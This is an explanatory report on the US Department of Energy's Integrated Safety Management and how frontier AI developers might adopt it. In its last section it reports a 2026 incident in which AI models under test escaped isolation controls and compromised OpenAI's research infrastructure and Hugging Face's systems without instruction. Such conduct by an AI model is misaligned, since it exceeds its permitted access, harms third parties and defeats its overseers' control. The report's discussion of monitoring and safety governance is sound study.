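# The US Department of Energy's Integrated Safety Management as a model for frontier AI developers

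## What is Integrated Safety Management, and how does it work?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) requires its laboratories and hazardous facilities to use Integrated Safety Management (ISM), a system for building safety into how they plan and carry out work. DOE introduced ISM in 1996. It consists of seven guiding principles, which are conditions an organization has to meet, and five core functions, which are steps that people repeat for each piece of work. DOE uses "safety" as shorthand for environment, safety and health, so ISM covers a chemical spill into a creek as well as a burned hand.

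A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Such a company could reasonably look to the DOE laboratories for a model of how to manage danger, because the laboratories also do novel and hazardous research, and private firms and universities run nearly all of them under government contract.

### Where it came from

The push for Integrated Safety Management came from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal board that reviews safety at DOE's defense nuclear facilities and advises the Secretary of Energy but cannot give orders. In 1990 it recommended that DOE identify which safety standards applied at certain facilities and how fully the facilities followed them. In 1992 it recommended stricter discipline in day-to-day operations. As part of its response, DOE required contractors to justify in writing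 each judgment that a requirement did not apply to them. The Board later acknowledged reports that this had taken more effort than it was worth.

In October 1995 the Board replaced both requests with Recommendation 95-2, DNFSB's *Safety Management* (1995). It advised DOE to build the necessary controls into the planning and execution of every major defense nuclear activity involving hazardous materials. Each operation was to have a safety management plan, with stricter plans for riskier operations, and DOE was to make compliance a term of the contract. The Board also warned that DOE's offices might not have enough qualified people to review the plans, and told DOE to find them.

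DOE's reply added the word "integrated" to the title. Secretary Hazel O'Leary responded in January 1996, according to the chronology in DOE's *Recommendation 95-2, Integrated Safety Management*. In April she sent the Board a plan for carrying out the recommendation, DOE's *Integrated Safety Management* (1996). DOE issued Policy 450.4 on October 15, 1996. The policy was broader than the Board's request, which concerned defense nuclear work. DOE's *Integrated Safety Management System Manual* (2006) quotes the original policy as calling for safety management in "all facets of work planning and execution". The Board did not close its recommendation until November 2006.

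The current text is Policy 450.4A, DOE's *Integrated Safety Management Policy* (2011), which replaced the 1996 policy and four others. DOE made minor changes to it in 2018, and DNFSB (2026) still listed that version in February 2026.

### The seven guiding principles

*Line management responsibility for safety* means that the managers who direct the work are accountable for the harm it might do. A laboratory still has a safety department, which advises, inspects and sometimes has to sign off on work, but the head of a research group cannot transfer that responsibility to it. Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory in California, expects its managers to be directly involved in planning, supervising and overseeing the work.

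*Clear roles and responsibilities* means that everyone on a job knows who is in charge and who may decide what. This is complicated in research because scientists often work for one manager in another manager's laboratory. Berkeley Lab therefore tells its division directors to define the whole management chain, including for collaborations with other laboratories, off-site work and subcontractors.

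Under the principle of *competence commensurate with responsibilities*, a manager does not give a task to someone who lacks the experience to do it safely. DOE also wants technically qualified managers who know the operation to make the decisions that affect safety, so an executive who could not follow the hazard analysis should not sign off on them.

*Balanced priorities* requires managers to allocate money and staff to safety as well as to the research program and operations. The policy makes protection of workers, the public and the environment "a priority whenever activities are planned and performed". This wording, which also appears in the safety clause of DOE's contracts, makes protection a priority but not the overriding one. Elsewhere DOE sets zero accidents as its ultimate goal, and the contract obliges the operator to ensure "adequate protection", which serves as a minimum. Beyond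 that minimum, the principle as written leaves managers to weigh further safety against schedule and cost.

Under *Identification of safety standards and requirements*, people evaluate the hazards before the work begins, and the parties then agree on a set of standards that would give adequate assurance of protection if everyone followed them. The contractor drafts the set and DOE decides whether it is good enough, a division of labor the Board had proposed in 1995.

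*Hazard controls tailored to work being performed* is the principle that most obviously suits research. A hazard control is a physical, technical or procedural measure that prevents a hazard from causing harm or limits the harm. Berkeley Lab explains that one-of-a-kind experiments create hazards that need their own controls, and that staff should review those controls whenever conditions change. DOE's contracts also include a preference for designing work to eliminate hazards.

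*Operations authorization* means agreeing on the conditions for starting and continuing an operation before it begins. Under the contract, DOE and the operator set these conditions together, and the conditions then bind the operator. The amount of documentation and the seniority of the people who must agree depend on how complex and hazardous the work is.

Besides the seven principles, DOE expects a culture in which staff can report safety problems to their managers without fear of punishment. Managers should rank those concerns by safety significance and resolve them openly, and all employees should keep what DOE calls a questioning attitude. These expectations appear in the policy but not in the contracts' safety clause, which dates from 2000. Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Safety Management System Description* (2019) includes them anyway, through four supplementary "safety culture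 elements" under which individual workers should challenge assumptions and investigate anomalies.

### The five core functions

The principles describe an organization. The core functions describe a job, in five steps:

1. Define the scope of work: turn the mission into tasks, set expectations and allocate resources.
2. Analyze the hazards: identify, study and categorize what could go wrong.
3. Develop and implement hazard controls: settle the applicable standards, choose the controls, and fix the limits within which the work counts as safe.
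4. Perform work within controls: confirm readiness, then do the job inside those limits.
5. Provide feedback and continuous improvement: find out whether the controls were adequate and change the next plan accordingly.

The fifth step leads back to the first, and the cycle runs at once for a whole site, for a single building and for a task that takes one afternoon. The cycle is more rigorous where the hazard is greater, which DOE's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) calls a "tailored and graded" approach.

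Sandia, a weapons and engineering laboratory operated by a Honeywell subsidiary, shows how grading works in practice. Every activity, including off-site work, goes through a hazard screening. The person planning the work answers questions in a software tool, and the answers place the facility in a class ranging from ordinary office to nuclear. At least four people review each screening: its author, a safety coordinator, a member of the screening team and the responsible department manager. Depending on the answers, the software adds specialists in explosives, biosafety, lasers or another of some twenty fields. Managers then decide separately whether to accept the scope of the work, approve the safety case (the documented argument that the work is safe) and authorize the start. An office move goes through the same system as an explosives test, but requires very little of the process.

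### One task through the cycle: aligning a laser

Suppose a physicist at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, which Stanford University runs for DOE, has to realign a laser in Class 4, the most hazardous class, after fitting a new mirror. SLAC says the direct beam of a Class 4 laser can injure eyes and skin, its light may be dangerous even after scattering off a dull surface, and it may set materials on fire. According to SLAC's *Class 3B and Class 4 Laser Eyewear Protection Requirements* (2026), the most common laser accident in research involves someone aligning a beam without adequate eyewear. The task is hypothetical, but the roles and rules come from SLAC's manual, chiefly the *Quick Start Summary* (2026) and *Class 3B and Class 4 Laser Operation Requirements* (2026).

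The "system laser safety officer" is responsible for *defining the work*. This officer is a qualified operator of the laser, not a member of the safety department, and the facility's program manager has assigned them line responsibility for its safe use. The officer and the physicist decide which beam, optics and power the job will use and who will be in the room. They then check whether the laser's written operating procedure already covers the job. For a short-lived or unusual task, the officer may add a job safety analysis. If the job alters the safety equipment, for instance by moving a shutter or bypassing an interlock (a switch that cuts the beam when someone opens a cover or a door), the officer must also prepare a form that lists the purpose of the change, the checks before and after it, and the names of the people who carry it out.

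*Analyzing the hazards* begins with a plan of the room that marks the zone where light may exceed the permissible exposure. During alignment, reflections and stray beams are hazards too. At half a meter, a diffuse reflection is typically 10,000 times less hazardous than the direct beam, but a stray beam that leaks through a mirror or bounces off an uncoated lens can be far stronger than a diffuse reflection. The analysis also has to cover non-optical hazards, such as high voltage and toxic fumes.

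SLAC ranks engineered *controls*, such as enclosures, barriers and interlocks, above procedures and protective equipment, which depend on the physicist's care. SLAC's *Core Laser Safety Practices* (2026) also calls for fixing all optics to the table, guiding the beam through irises, using the lowest intensity that will do and, where possible, aligning with a separate low-power laser. Eyewear matched to the wavelength and power is the last line of defense. The system officer writes the hazards and controls into the operating procedure, which the program manager, a safety coordinator and the laboratory's laser safety officer must then approve. The laser safety officer is a specialist who reports to the chief safety officer, not to the research managers.

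*The start* requires approval of the facility and the physicist, as well as the procedure, before the physicist may switch on the beam. The laser safety officer inspects the facility and lists what the staff must fix before it can be approved to operate. That approval normally lasts a year, and 18 months at most. To be approved, the physicist needs formal training, practice on the laser in question, a medical eye examination, and the consent of their supervisor and both laser officers.

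Several people can stop the work. The physicist must stop and ask for instructions when something looks unsafe or the procedure does not clearly cover the situation. The system officer suspends operation if the controls are inadequate. The laser safety officer may halt any laser operation in the laboratory, and only the chief safety officer or the laboratory director can overrule this.

*Feedback* starts when the physicist reports a problem, such as a reflection that the procedure missed, and the system officer revises the procedure. The laser safety officer inspects the facility at least every 18 months and compares the written procedure with what people do there. This officer also looks for trends in reported problems and takes them to a committee of laser experts.

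Other laboratories arrange the details differently. Berkeley Lab (2026) keeps its authorizations in a database, where the laser safety officer registers a "thumbs-up", and issues temporary ones for short jobs. Jefferson Lab's *Drive Laser Alignment in the LERF Vault* (2019), an actual alignment procedure, covers one 30-watt Class 4 laser in one room. Its form has an expiry date, a signature block and an attached hazard analysis. SLAC's arrangement shows most clearly how the person who runs the laser writes the safety case, while a specialist outside that chain of command can refuse to accept it. SLAC's list of approvals for such a job includes no DOE official, because DOE controls the work less directly, through the contract.

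### What gives it force

Under DOE's distinctions, a policy only sets expectations, an order places requirements on federal staff, and a guide offers acceptable but optional ways to comply. A private operator must meet the requirements in its contract.

The central provision is a clause in the federal acquisition rules at 48 CFR 970.5223-1, DOE's *Integration of Environment, Safety, and Health Into Work Planning and Execution* (2000). It requires the contractor to follow the seven principles and five functions. The contractor must write down its safety management system, submit it to DOE's contracting officer for approval, and then manage all its work accordingly. Each year the contractor must also propose safety objectives for DOE's approval and identify the resources to meet them. If the contractor fails to correct a violation, or causes substantial harm or imminent danger, the contracting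 officer may order all or part of the work to stop. The contractor gets no extra time or fee for the interruption. It must also put a similar clause, including the right to stop work, into subcontracts for complex or hazardous work on the site.

DOE can check a laboratory against its written system description. Sandia's was updated annually and had reached its tenth revision by November 2019. It names the screening tool, the reviewers and the decision points described above, so an inspector can ask whether a given screening took place and who signed it.

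DOE Order 450.2, *Integrated Safety Management* (2011), sets out the department's own duties and expressly does not apply to contractors. DOE line managers must describe in writing how they ensure that their offices and their contractors have working ISM systems. They also decide whether each contractor's description of its system is adequate, how often the contractor must update that description, and when a site must formally declare the state of its system. They cannot delegate DOE's responsibility for adequate protection to a contractor.

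Many other DOE orders do reach contractors, through a separate clause that lists the directives in force at each site. DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), for example, instructs contracting officers to write its requirements into the affected contracts. When DOE cancels an order, requirements already in a contract remain binding until someone amends the contract. In August 2026, DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* still includes Order 450.2 after those changes.

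Two federal regulations add requirements that have the force of law. The nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830, requires the operator of a nuclear facility with significant radiological hazards to establish a "safety basis", meaning an analysis of the facility and its work together with the controls that keep both safe. Under this rule, DOE does review the particular facility's analysis. It records its judgment in a report and can impose conditions, and a facility that breaches one of its safety limits needs DOE's authorization to restart. The *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy* says that DOE expects a contractor with a sound ISM system to have little left to do to satisfy this rule. The worker safety rule, 10 CFR 851, requires contractors to run a worker safety and health program at DOE sites, nuclear or not.

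DOE can impose civil penalties for violations of the nuclear safety rule, but only if the violation relates to nuclear safety. The worker safety rule has its own penalty provisions. If a weakness in the ISM system breaks neither rule, DOE has to rely on the contract, under which it can withhold approval, order work to stop, or reduce the contractor's fee for poor safety performance.

DOE holds nearly all of these powers, and it also funds the research and owns the sites. Berkeley Lab tells its division directors that DOE is "both landlord and regulator". The DNFSB is independent of DOE, but it oversees only the defense nuclear facilities and can only give advice.

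## Has it made the DOE laboratories safer?

ISM has made hazardous work at DOE's sites more formal, but the evidence that it has made the sites safer is weak. DOE required every site to adopt ISM under a single policy, which left no comparison group, and included no way to measure its effect. Most of the evidence comes from the nuclear weapons sites.

### The Board's review after ten years

In January 2006 the DNFSB sent the Secretary of Energy a technical report, TECH-36, on how well ISM was working at seven weapons sites. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees all seven. Board member Bruce Matthews wrote the report with help from a former member and the Board's staff. The reviewers spent two days at each site, where they typically interviewed five managers and watched three operations. They asked the people doing the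 work what the hazards were and which controls protected them.

Matthews likened this method to the snap judgments in Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink*. He also used earlier assessments by DOE and the Board and DOE's incident database. His ranking of the sites, which he made by comparing them in pairs, is therefore an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

| Site | Type | Serious accidents investigated since 1990 | What the reviewers found |
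|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | Laboratory | 4 | Adopted the basics of ISM only recently; workers found the planning process cumbersome |
| Los Alamos | Laboratory | 12 | A leader in the mid-1990s until other priorities took over; informal research work; some nuclear safety documents 2 to 10 years out of date |
| Sandia | Laboratory | 1 | Skilled staff mostly worked safely, but often without an approved process |
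| Nevada Test Site | Test site | 4 | Formal habits from mining and underground nuclear tests; as effective as the plants |
| Pantex | Production plant | 1 | Typically two years of planning before work starts; some operators could not identify hazards and controls |
| Savannah River (tritium) | Production plant | 1 | Probably the best example of ISM; managers walk the floor every week |
| Y-12 | Production plant | 5 | Recovered from serious problems within about two years, while the workload was low |

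The accident counts are not adjusted for a site's size or the danger of its work, so they are a poor basis for comparing sites.

Matthews wrote that "the answer is not clear" on whether the sites had become safer. The problem was execution rather than requirements. Sites planned work formally, identified hazards, briefed workers before jobs and authorized hazardous work, but how well they did so varied. Execution was weakest on individual tasks, especially in research and other nonroutine work. More than 40 percent of the incidents in DOE's database involved failures to analyze hazards or to develop and apply controls.

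The production plants ranked well ahead of the laboratories. Plants repeat the same operations, and companies with long-standing safety cultures had run them. Laboratory staff valued intellectual freedom, and some saw ISM as paperwork that DOE had forced on them. These differences make it hard to credit ISM for the plants' results. Matthews traced Savannah River's strength partly to habits from two earlier operators, DuPont and Westinghouse. When reviewers asked people how they would have done a job five years earlier, some said that only the paperwork had changed.

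ISM may still suit research. Savannah River had an effective process for controlling research, and Matthews thought it worked largely because the researchers had developed it themselves. He also found very good programs in some parts of the laboratories. He was more worried about automated hazard screening, which he thought sites were coming to rely on too heavily. One person told the reviewers that it could allow people "to suspend rational thought". Sandia later began having staff review each screening, which addresses part of that concern.

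DOE largely accepted the diagnosis. In a December 2005 draft manual, it acknowledged "substantial variances" among sites in their familiarity with ISM, their commitment to it and its effectiveness, but maintained that the basic framework was sound.

### Injury rates and accident counts

The most favorable statistic is the rate of lost-workday cases, meaning work injuries and illnesses that cause lost working time. Matthews reported that this rate fell by more than half at DOE sites over 12 years, in data ending in 2004. DOE's internal oversight office had also concluded that sites with mature ISM systems had fewer reportable injuries.

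The rate began to fall around 1992, about four years before DOE adopted ISM. It had been nearly 50 percent lower before 1990 than in the early 1990s, so the decline mostly returned it to its earlier level. Matthews thought the whole trend might be an accounting artifact. The link between mature systems and fewer injuries may also exist because well-run sites are likely to have both.

Incentives can also distort the figures. Matthews warned that workers might hide injuries for fear of retaliation, and that managers might downgrade incidents to protect their performance pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described a Los Alamos contract in *Nuclear And Worker Safety* (2007). The contract offered the operator extra fees for, among other things, lower rates of illness and injury. NNSA officials told GAO they feared that such incentives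 would reduce reporting instead of accidents.

Even an accurate injury count would be a poor guide to severe accidents, because a laboratory can reduce falls and strains without getting better at handling plutonium. While lost-workday cases fell, the numbers of serious accident investigations, nuclear safety enforcement actions and operational emergencies did not decline.

The worst accidents are so rare that counting them is a poor way to judge whether a safety system works. If a site has one every twenty years on average, and each is independent of the last, it has a 61 percent chance of going a decade without one. Halving the risk would raise that chance to 78 percent, so a decade without such an accident would be unsurprising in either case.

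GAO focused mainly on the three weapons laboratories: Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Its auditors examined nearly 100 reports issued since 2000 and found nearly 60 accidents or near misses serious enough for a formal investigation. No one died, but many of the accidents badly injured workers or damaged facilities. DOE had cited Los Alamos and Livermore eight times for breaking nuclear safety rules, with penalties of nearly $4 million. The auditors blamed lax attitudes toward procedures, a failure to find and fix problems, and weak oversight by NNSA's local offices.

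NNSA generally accepted the report but called the laboratories' safety record impressive, given the number of employees, the years covered and the danger of the work. NNSA had a point about the numbers, because GAO gave no accident rate per worker and no comparable count from before 1996. GAO's total of nearly 60 therefore cannot show whether safety had improved.

The auditors' more damaging finding was that NNSA itself could not establish whether the laboratories had become safer. NNSA mostly tracked whether they had written policies, trained staff and completed corrective actions on time. It had no good measure of whether these steps reduced the danger.

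GAO considered the ideas behind ISM sound and attributed the problems to poor implementation. That is only partly convincing, because if every accident is treated as a failure to apply ISM, accidents can never be evidence against ISM itself. If experienced researchers repeatedly ignore or work around a system, that is a weakness in the system, even if its five steps are sensible.

### How it failed in particular accidents

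The best-documented failure in research involved a Class 4 laser, the same class as in the SLAC alignment example. On July 14, 2004, the director of Los Alamos briefed the whole staff on the importance of following safety and security procedures. About an hour later, the laser injured a student's eye. Odom gives the investigators' account in *Los Alamos Laser Eye Injury Investigation*.

A senior researcher wanted to show the student some soil particles floating in a vacuum chamber. He planned to light them with the laser's flash lamp, and he believed that disconnecting a cable had stopped the laser from firing. Neither of them wore protective eyewear. He looked into the chamber, saw the particles and invited her to look. The laser was firing, and a pulse made a hole about 0.4 millimeters wide in her retina, permanently damaging the central vision in that eye. Investigators later measured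 the light where her eye had probably been. With the laser firing, it was 840 to 1,040 times the permissible exposure, depending on the mode. The lamp alone would have produced 4 percent of the limit.

The laboratory had approved a hazard control plan and a work document for the basic experiment, but neither covered looking at the particles, and one step in the work document read only "Set up the experiment". In ISM's terms, the failure began with *defining the work*: the researcher did not recognize that he had started a new task, so nobody analyzed its hazards. *Performing work within controls* had also failed. He and his students habitually worked without eyewear, and a bypass box allowed the laser to run while the laboratory door was open.

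A co-worker had warned the researcher and the students about both practices. The students put their eyewear back on for a time, but the researcher ignored the warning. His managers had approved the vague work document without visiting his laboratory, and they assumed from his scientific awards that he worked safely. The investigators concluded that the rules for planning work could have prevented the accident if people had followed them. The laboratory did not monitor people's work effectively.

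The director suspended all but critical operations on July 16 because of the injury and a security scare over missing classified hard drives. GAO estimated that the ten-month shutdown cost $121 million to $370 million in lost productivity. Burns and Keilers (2004), in *Los Alamos Report for Week Ending September 17, 2004*, told the DNFSB that the behavior behind the laser accident had contributed to the decision and had undone improvements in work planning that the laboratory had spent heavily on over the previous year. They also reported that NNSA and the laboratory, under mounting schedule pressure, planned to narrow the reviews that would precede the restart.

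Laser incidents at other DOE sites followed a similar pattern. The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of DOE contractors, examined 31 of them in its *Analysis of Laser Safety Occurrences in 2005-2011*. In 11, someone deliberately bypassed an interlock or discovered one that did not work. Reviewers traced the incidents most often to the third core function, developing and implementing hazard controls. Only four of the incidents caused injuries.

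*Feedback and improvement* failed at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. In 2000 a technician was troubleshooting a glovebox, a sealed unit for handling radioactive material, when a fitting leaked plutonium into a room where eight people were present. At least four of them took in far more than the annual limit. According to GAO, the same glovebox had a similar release two years earlier, with some of the same people present. Another release in 2003 affected the same group of employees.

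A failure at one site can also cause an accident at another. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is an underground repository in New Mexico for radioactive waste from the weapons program. In February 2014 a container burst there and contaminated 21 workers at low levels. Staff at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salt residues, organic cat litter and a neutralizing agent. A DOE-appointed investigation team could not establish the cause with certainty but was confident that a heat-producing reaction had forced the lid open, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mix of cat litter, salts blamed for accident at nuclear waste storage* (2015).

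That suggests Los Alamos failed at *analyzing the hazards*, since nobody stopped a potentially reactive mixture from going into the container. At the repository, the *hazard controls* were weak. DOE (2016) attributed the release of radioactive material and the slow response to an inadequate ventilation system, made worse by deteriorating safety programs and safety culture. Matthews had warned eight years earlier that it was often unclear who was responsible where one organization's work met another's.

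### Outside checks in 2025 and 2026

DOE announced in 2000 that it had completed the initial introduction of ISM at all its sites. In later years, its own oversight office noted shortcomings but generally judged the programs adequate. The Board and GAO, both outside the department, were more willing to ask whether people followed the system. The Board has been losing the access and staff it needs for this scrutiny.

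By March 2026 the Board's letterhead listed only one member, Patricia Lee. In a letter that month, the Board told the Secretary of Energy that it could not draw up its yearly list of DOE safety standards to review because DOE had changed how it managed and communicated revisions (DNFSB, 2026). The relationship had worked better in early 2025, when NNSA adopted most of the Board staff's suggestions on two explosives safety documents. But in December 2025 NNSA cancelled the directives for regular reviews by its Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety. Those reviews had been an internal check on nuclear safety for nearly two decades.

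The dispute grew sharper over the following months. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July that DOE had explicitly denied eight of its requests for access between January and June. The Board described its access problems as the most significant in its history. NNSA excluded the Board's staff from:

- its regular safety and operations call with the weapons sites;
- planning meetings about upgrades to buildings and equipment;
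- council meetings on subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

It also withheld the schedule for those experiments, a weekly report from Y-12, and full versions of the reports and safety schedules from Nevada. In the eighth and perhaps most serious refusal, NNSA would not show the Board the technical reviews behind its permanent exemptions of two Pantex projects from the nuclear safety rule, 10 CFR 830.

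This is the Board's account. NNSA's stated reasons were that some of the material was preliminary or internal and that some concerned facilities outside the Board's remit. In three of the eight cases, NNSA still supplied presentation slides or redacted reports. But the law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, and DOE acknowledged in its 2024 reference guide that this includes deliberative material. The Board said the restrictions had already prevented it from reviewing the testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray electrical energy.

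DOE was meanwhile rewriting many of the rules. In May 2026 it added expiry provisions to more than 20 regulations, including some on nuclear power. *DOE moves to sunset 'outdated' regulations* (Marshall, 2026) quotes critics who objected that DOE had bypassed the public comment process. In August DOE changed about 58 directives, 34 of which applied to Berkeley Lab through its contract.

DOE argues that outdated and duplicative requirements take scientists away from their work. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department says it is acting on more than three decades of recommendations from Congress, GAO, the National Academies and others, while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. Berkeley Lab likewise told its staff that the changes do not weaken the commitment to integrated safety management.

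The earlier reviews support part of this case. Matthews heard repeated complaints that ISM had become a paper exercise, and investigators found overly complex and unclear safety procedures during the shutdowns at Los Alamos and Livermore. A shorter rulebook could well be safer if people are more likely to follow it. However, GAO also urged DOE to keep enough independent oversight and to measure results. Removing requirements while restricting what the Board can see makes it harder for anyone outside DOE to tell whether the simplification has gone too far.

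ISM seems to have survived the changes. Berkeley Lab's *Our Safety Culture* still cites Policy 450.4A as the source of DOE's expectations, and the August 5, 2026 order *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* still refers to self-assessments of ISM.

The status of some supporting orders is less clear. Besides the ISM order, Fermilab kept the orders on accident investigations and employee concerns in its contract. On August 18, 2026, it removed Order 232.2A, on reporting safety incidents, and Order 442.2, which gave staff a formal way to pursue technical disagreements about safety. The incident-reporting order directly supported ISM's feedback step. According to DOE's *DOE O 232.2A, Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), the order's purpose was to promote organizational learning in line with ISM.

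Removal from one contract does not prove that DOE abolished either requirement, and Fermilab's list gives no reason. DOE may have moved the content elsewhere. Its nuclear energy office had already replaced Order 232.2A at its own facilities with a separate order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025). The August 2026 order on operating experience also relies on sites continuing to produce incident reports for DOE to analyze. It is unclear which order, if any, now requires Fermilab to produce these reports, or what has replaced the formal route for technical dissent.

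## What would it look like inside an AI developer, and who has proposed it?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that explicitly calls for AI developers to adopt Integrated Safety Management (ISM). Several researchers have proposed that developers borrow from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and some of what they propose closely resembles ISM.

Most writing that compares AI with nuclear technology is about subjects other than ISM. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She sorted them into work on the early atomic age, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last of these is relatively new in this literature, and researchers working on it mostly study how regulators and operators manage risk in power stations, aviation and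 finance. She does not mention ISM in her discussion.

### The nearest proposals

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose the fullest scheme in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. They want developers to trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate their likelihood, as is done in nuclear power and aviation. They also want developers to state a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. Their model is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They argue that regulators should set the equivalent for AI, and that developers should set and document their own until regulators do.

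The developer then turns the tolerance into pairs of measurements, one for danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. In an invented example, if a model scores 60 percent on a hacking benchmark, its developer must reach a particular level of security, which keeps the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. If the developer cannot reach that level, it halts development until it can.

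Campos and colleagues base their proposed organizational structure largely on corporate and financial practice. A senior manager is responsible for each risk, a chief risk officer challenges those managers but makes no risk decisions, and internal auditors report to the board. Under ISM, one person at SLAC is responsible for one laser, whereas an executive under this scheme might be responsible for cyberattack risk across every model the company trains and might never meet the people running a particular test. The timing is closer to ISM's, since Campos and colleagues want most of the risk work finished before the final training run. They argue that strong containment takes a long time to build and that an approaching release date creates pressure to compromise.

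*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes the closest match to ISM's way of starting and stopping work. She imagines that the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas), without taking a position on whether it should. In her design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. A designated colleague would carry out the instruction, and would avoid contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would make the final decision.

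Her precedents include the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line may pull, and stop-work authority, which lets construction and factory workers refuse a dangerous job without punishment. She concedes that someone could use such a power for sabotage. She also notes that the legal right to refuse work protects an individual but does not let them halt a whole project. SLAC handles this by dividing the power between the physicist, who can stop their own job, and the laser safety officer, who can stop any laser in the laboratory.

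Hastings-Woodhouse adds checkpoints at which the technical team must present a safety case and win a supermajority of the board. These occur before and after pre-training (the first main stage of training), before internal deployment, and before anyone gives the model access to more systems, data or computing power. They amount to operations authorization. She mentions DOE only as one of several agencies with a formal channel for staff dissent, the kind of procedure that Fermilab dropped from its contract in August 2026. She prefers the version at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors. There, a three-person panel reviews the disagreement, ideally with members from outside the dissenter's chain of command.

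*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what would make a company take safety seriously. Its nuclear case study cites research that found people in Japan had overlooked uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while formally complying with procedure. Staff at the weapons sites made a similar but milder complaint to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's reviewers, calling ISM a paper exercise.

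The paper recommends six changes to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would, for example, document how they engaged with safety problems, record risk trade-offs and the reasons for them, and avoid relying too much on automated decisions about risk. A federal body could certify companies that follow these practices. The incentive would be a cap on liability, like the one nuclear operators have had since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues would also keep AI companies responsible for harm that others do with their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable when poor security lets a third party cause damage. Liability would have to provide some of the incentive that DOE's contracts provide for following ISM.

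*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws another lesson from safety-critical engineering, that a system that keeps changing needs continuous risk management more than a one-off certificate. On this view, auditors should check whether staff actively look for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether the company has a policy. The Board's reviewers did something similar when they asked workers at the weapons sites to name the hazards they faced.

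### How developers manage danger now

The main public instrument is the frontier safety framework, a policy in which a developer says which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards they require. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development as well for those that reach its "Critical" threshold.

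Outsiders can hold companies to very little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices already in one another's policies. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. Seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors. The criteria adapt the scheme by Campos and colleagues, and both papers come from the same organization, SaferAI, so the scores measure how closely the policies match one group's ideal. They also cover only written policies, which may be better or worse than what staff do.

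The main structural difference between frontier safety frameworks and ISM is what triggers extra safeguards. The frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, while ISM ties them to each piece of work, so every training run, test and internal use would get its own analysis, however familiar the model. A less capable model with wide access to a company's systems may be more dangerous than a more capable one that can only answer questions, yet a capability threshold would treat the more capable one more strictly. Security against theft still has to depend on a model's capabilities rather than its current task, because a thief who copies the model can use it for anything.

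Developers' frameworks have covered internal work unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, applies to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones.

An accident moved OpenAI toward work-based triggers. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and staff then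 examined each workload individually to decide whether it could safely resume.

That is close to how ISM treats work, although OpenAI did it after the accident. The monitoring rules that followed combine both triggers. They apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to tests, if the work involves tools and the model is above a certain capability. For Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, they apply to any use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

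In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the details. The senior leader of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in their performance review. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then consider the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them.

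A veto under these rules would amount to a refusal of operations authorization. The dissenting report includes its own risk assessment, and the training team must respond to it. Approval can also lapse. 卜 reports that OpenAI is to immediately start pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might undermine a safety case.

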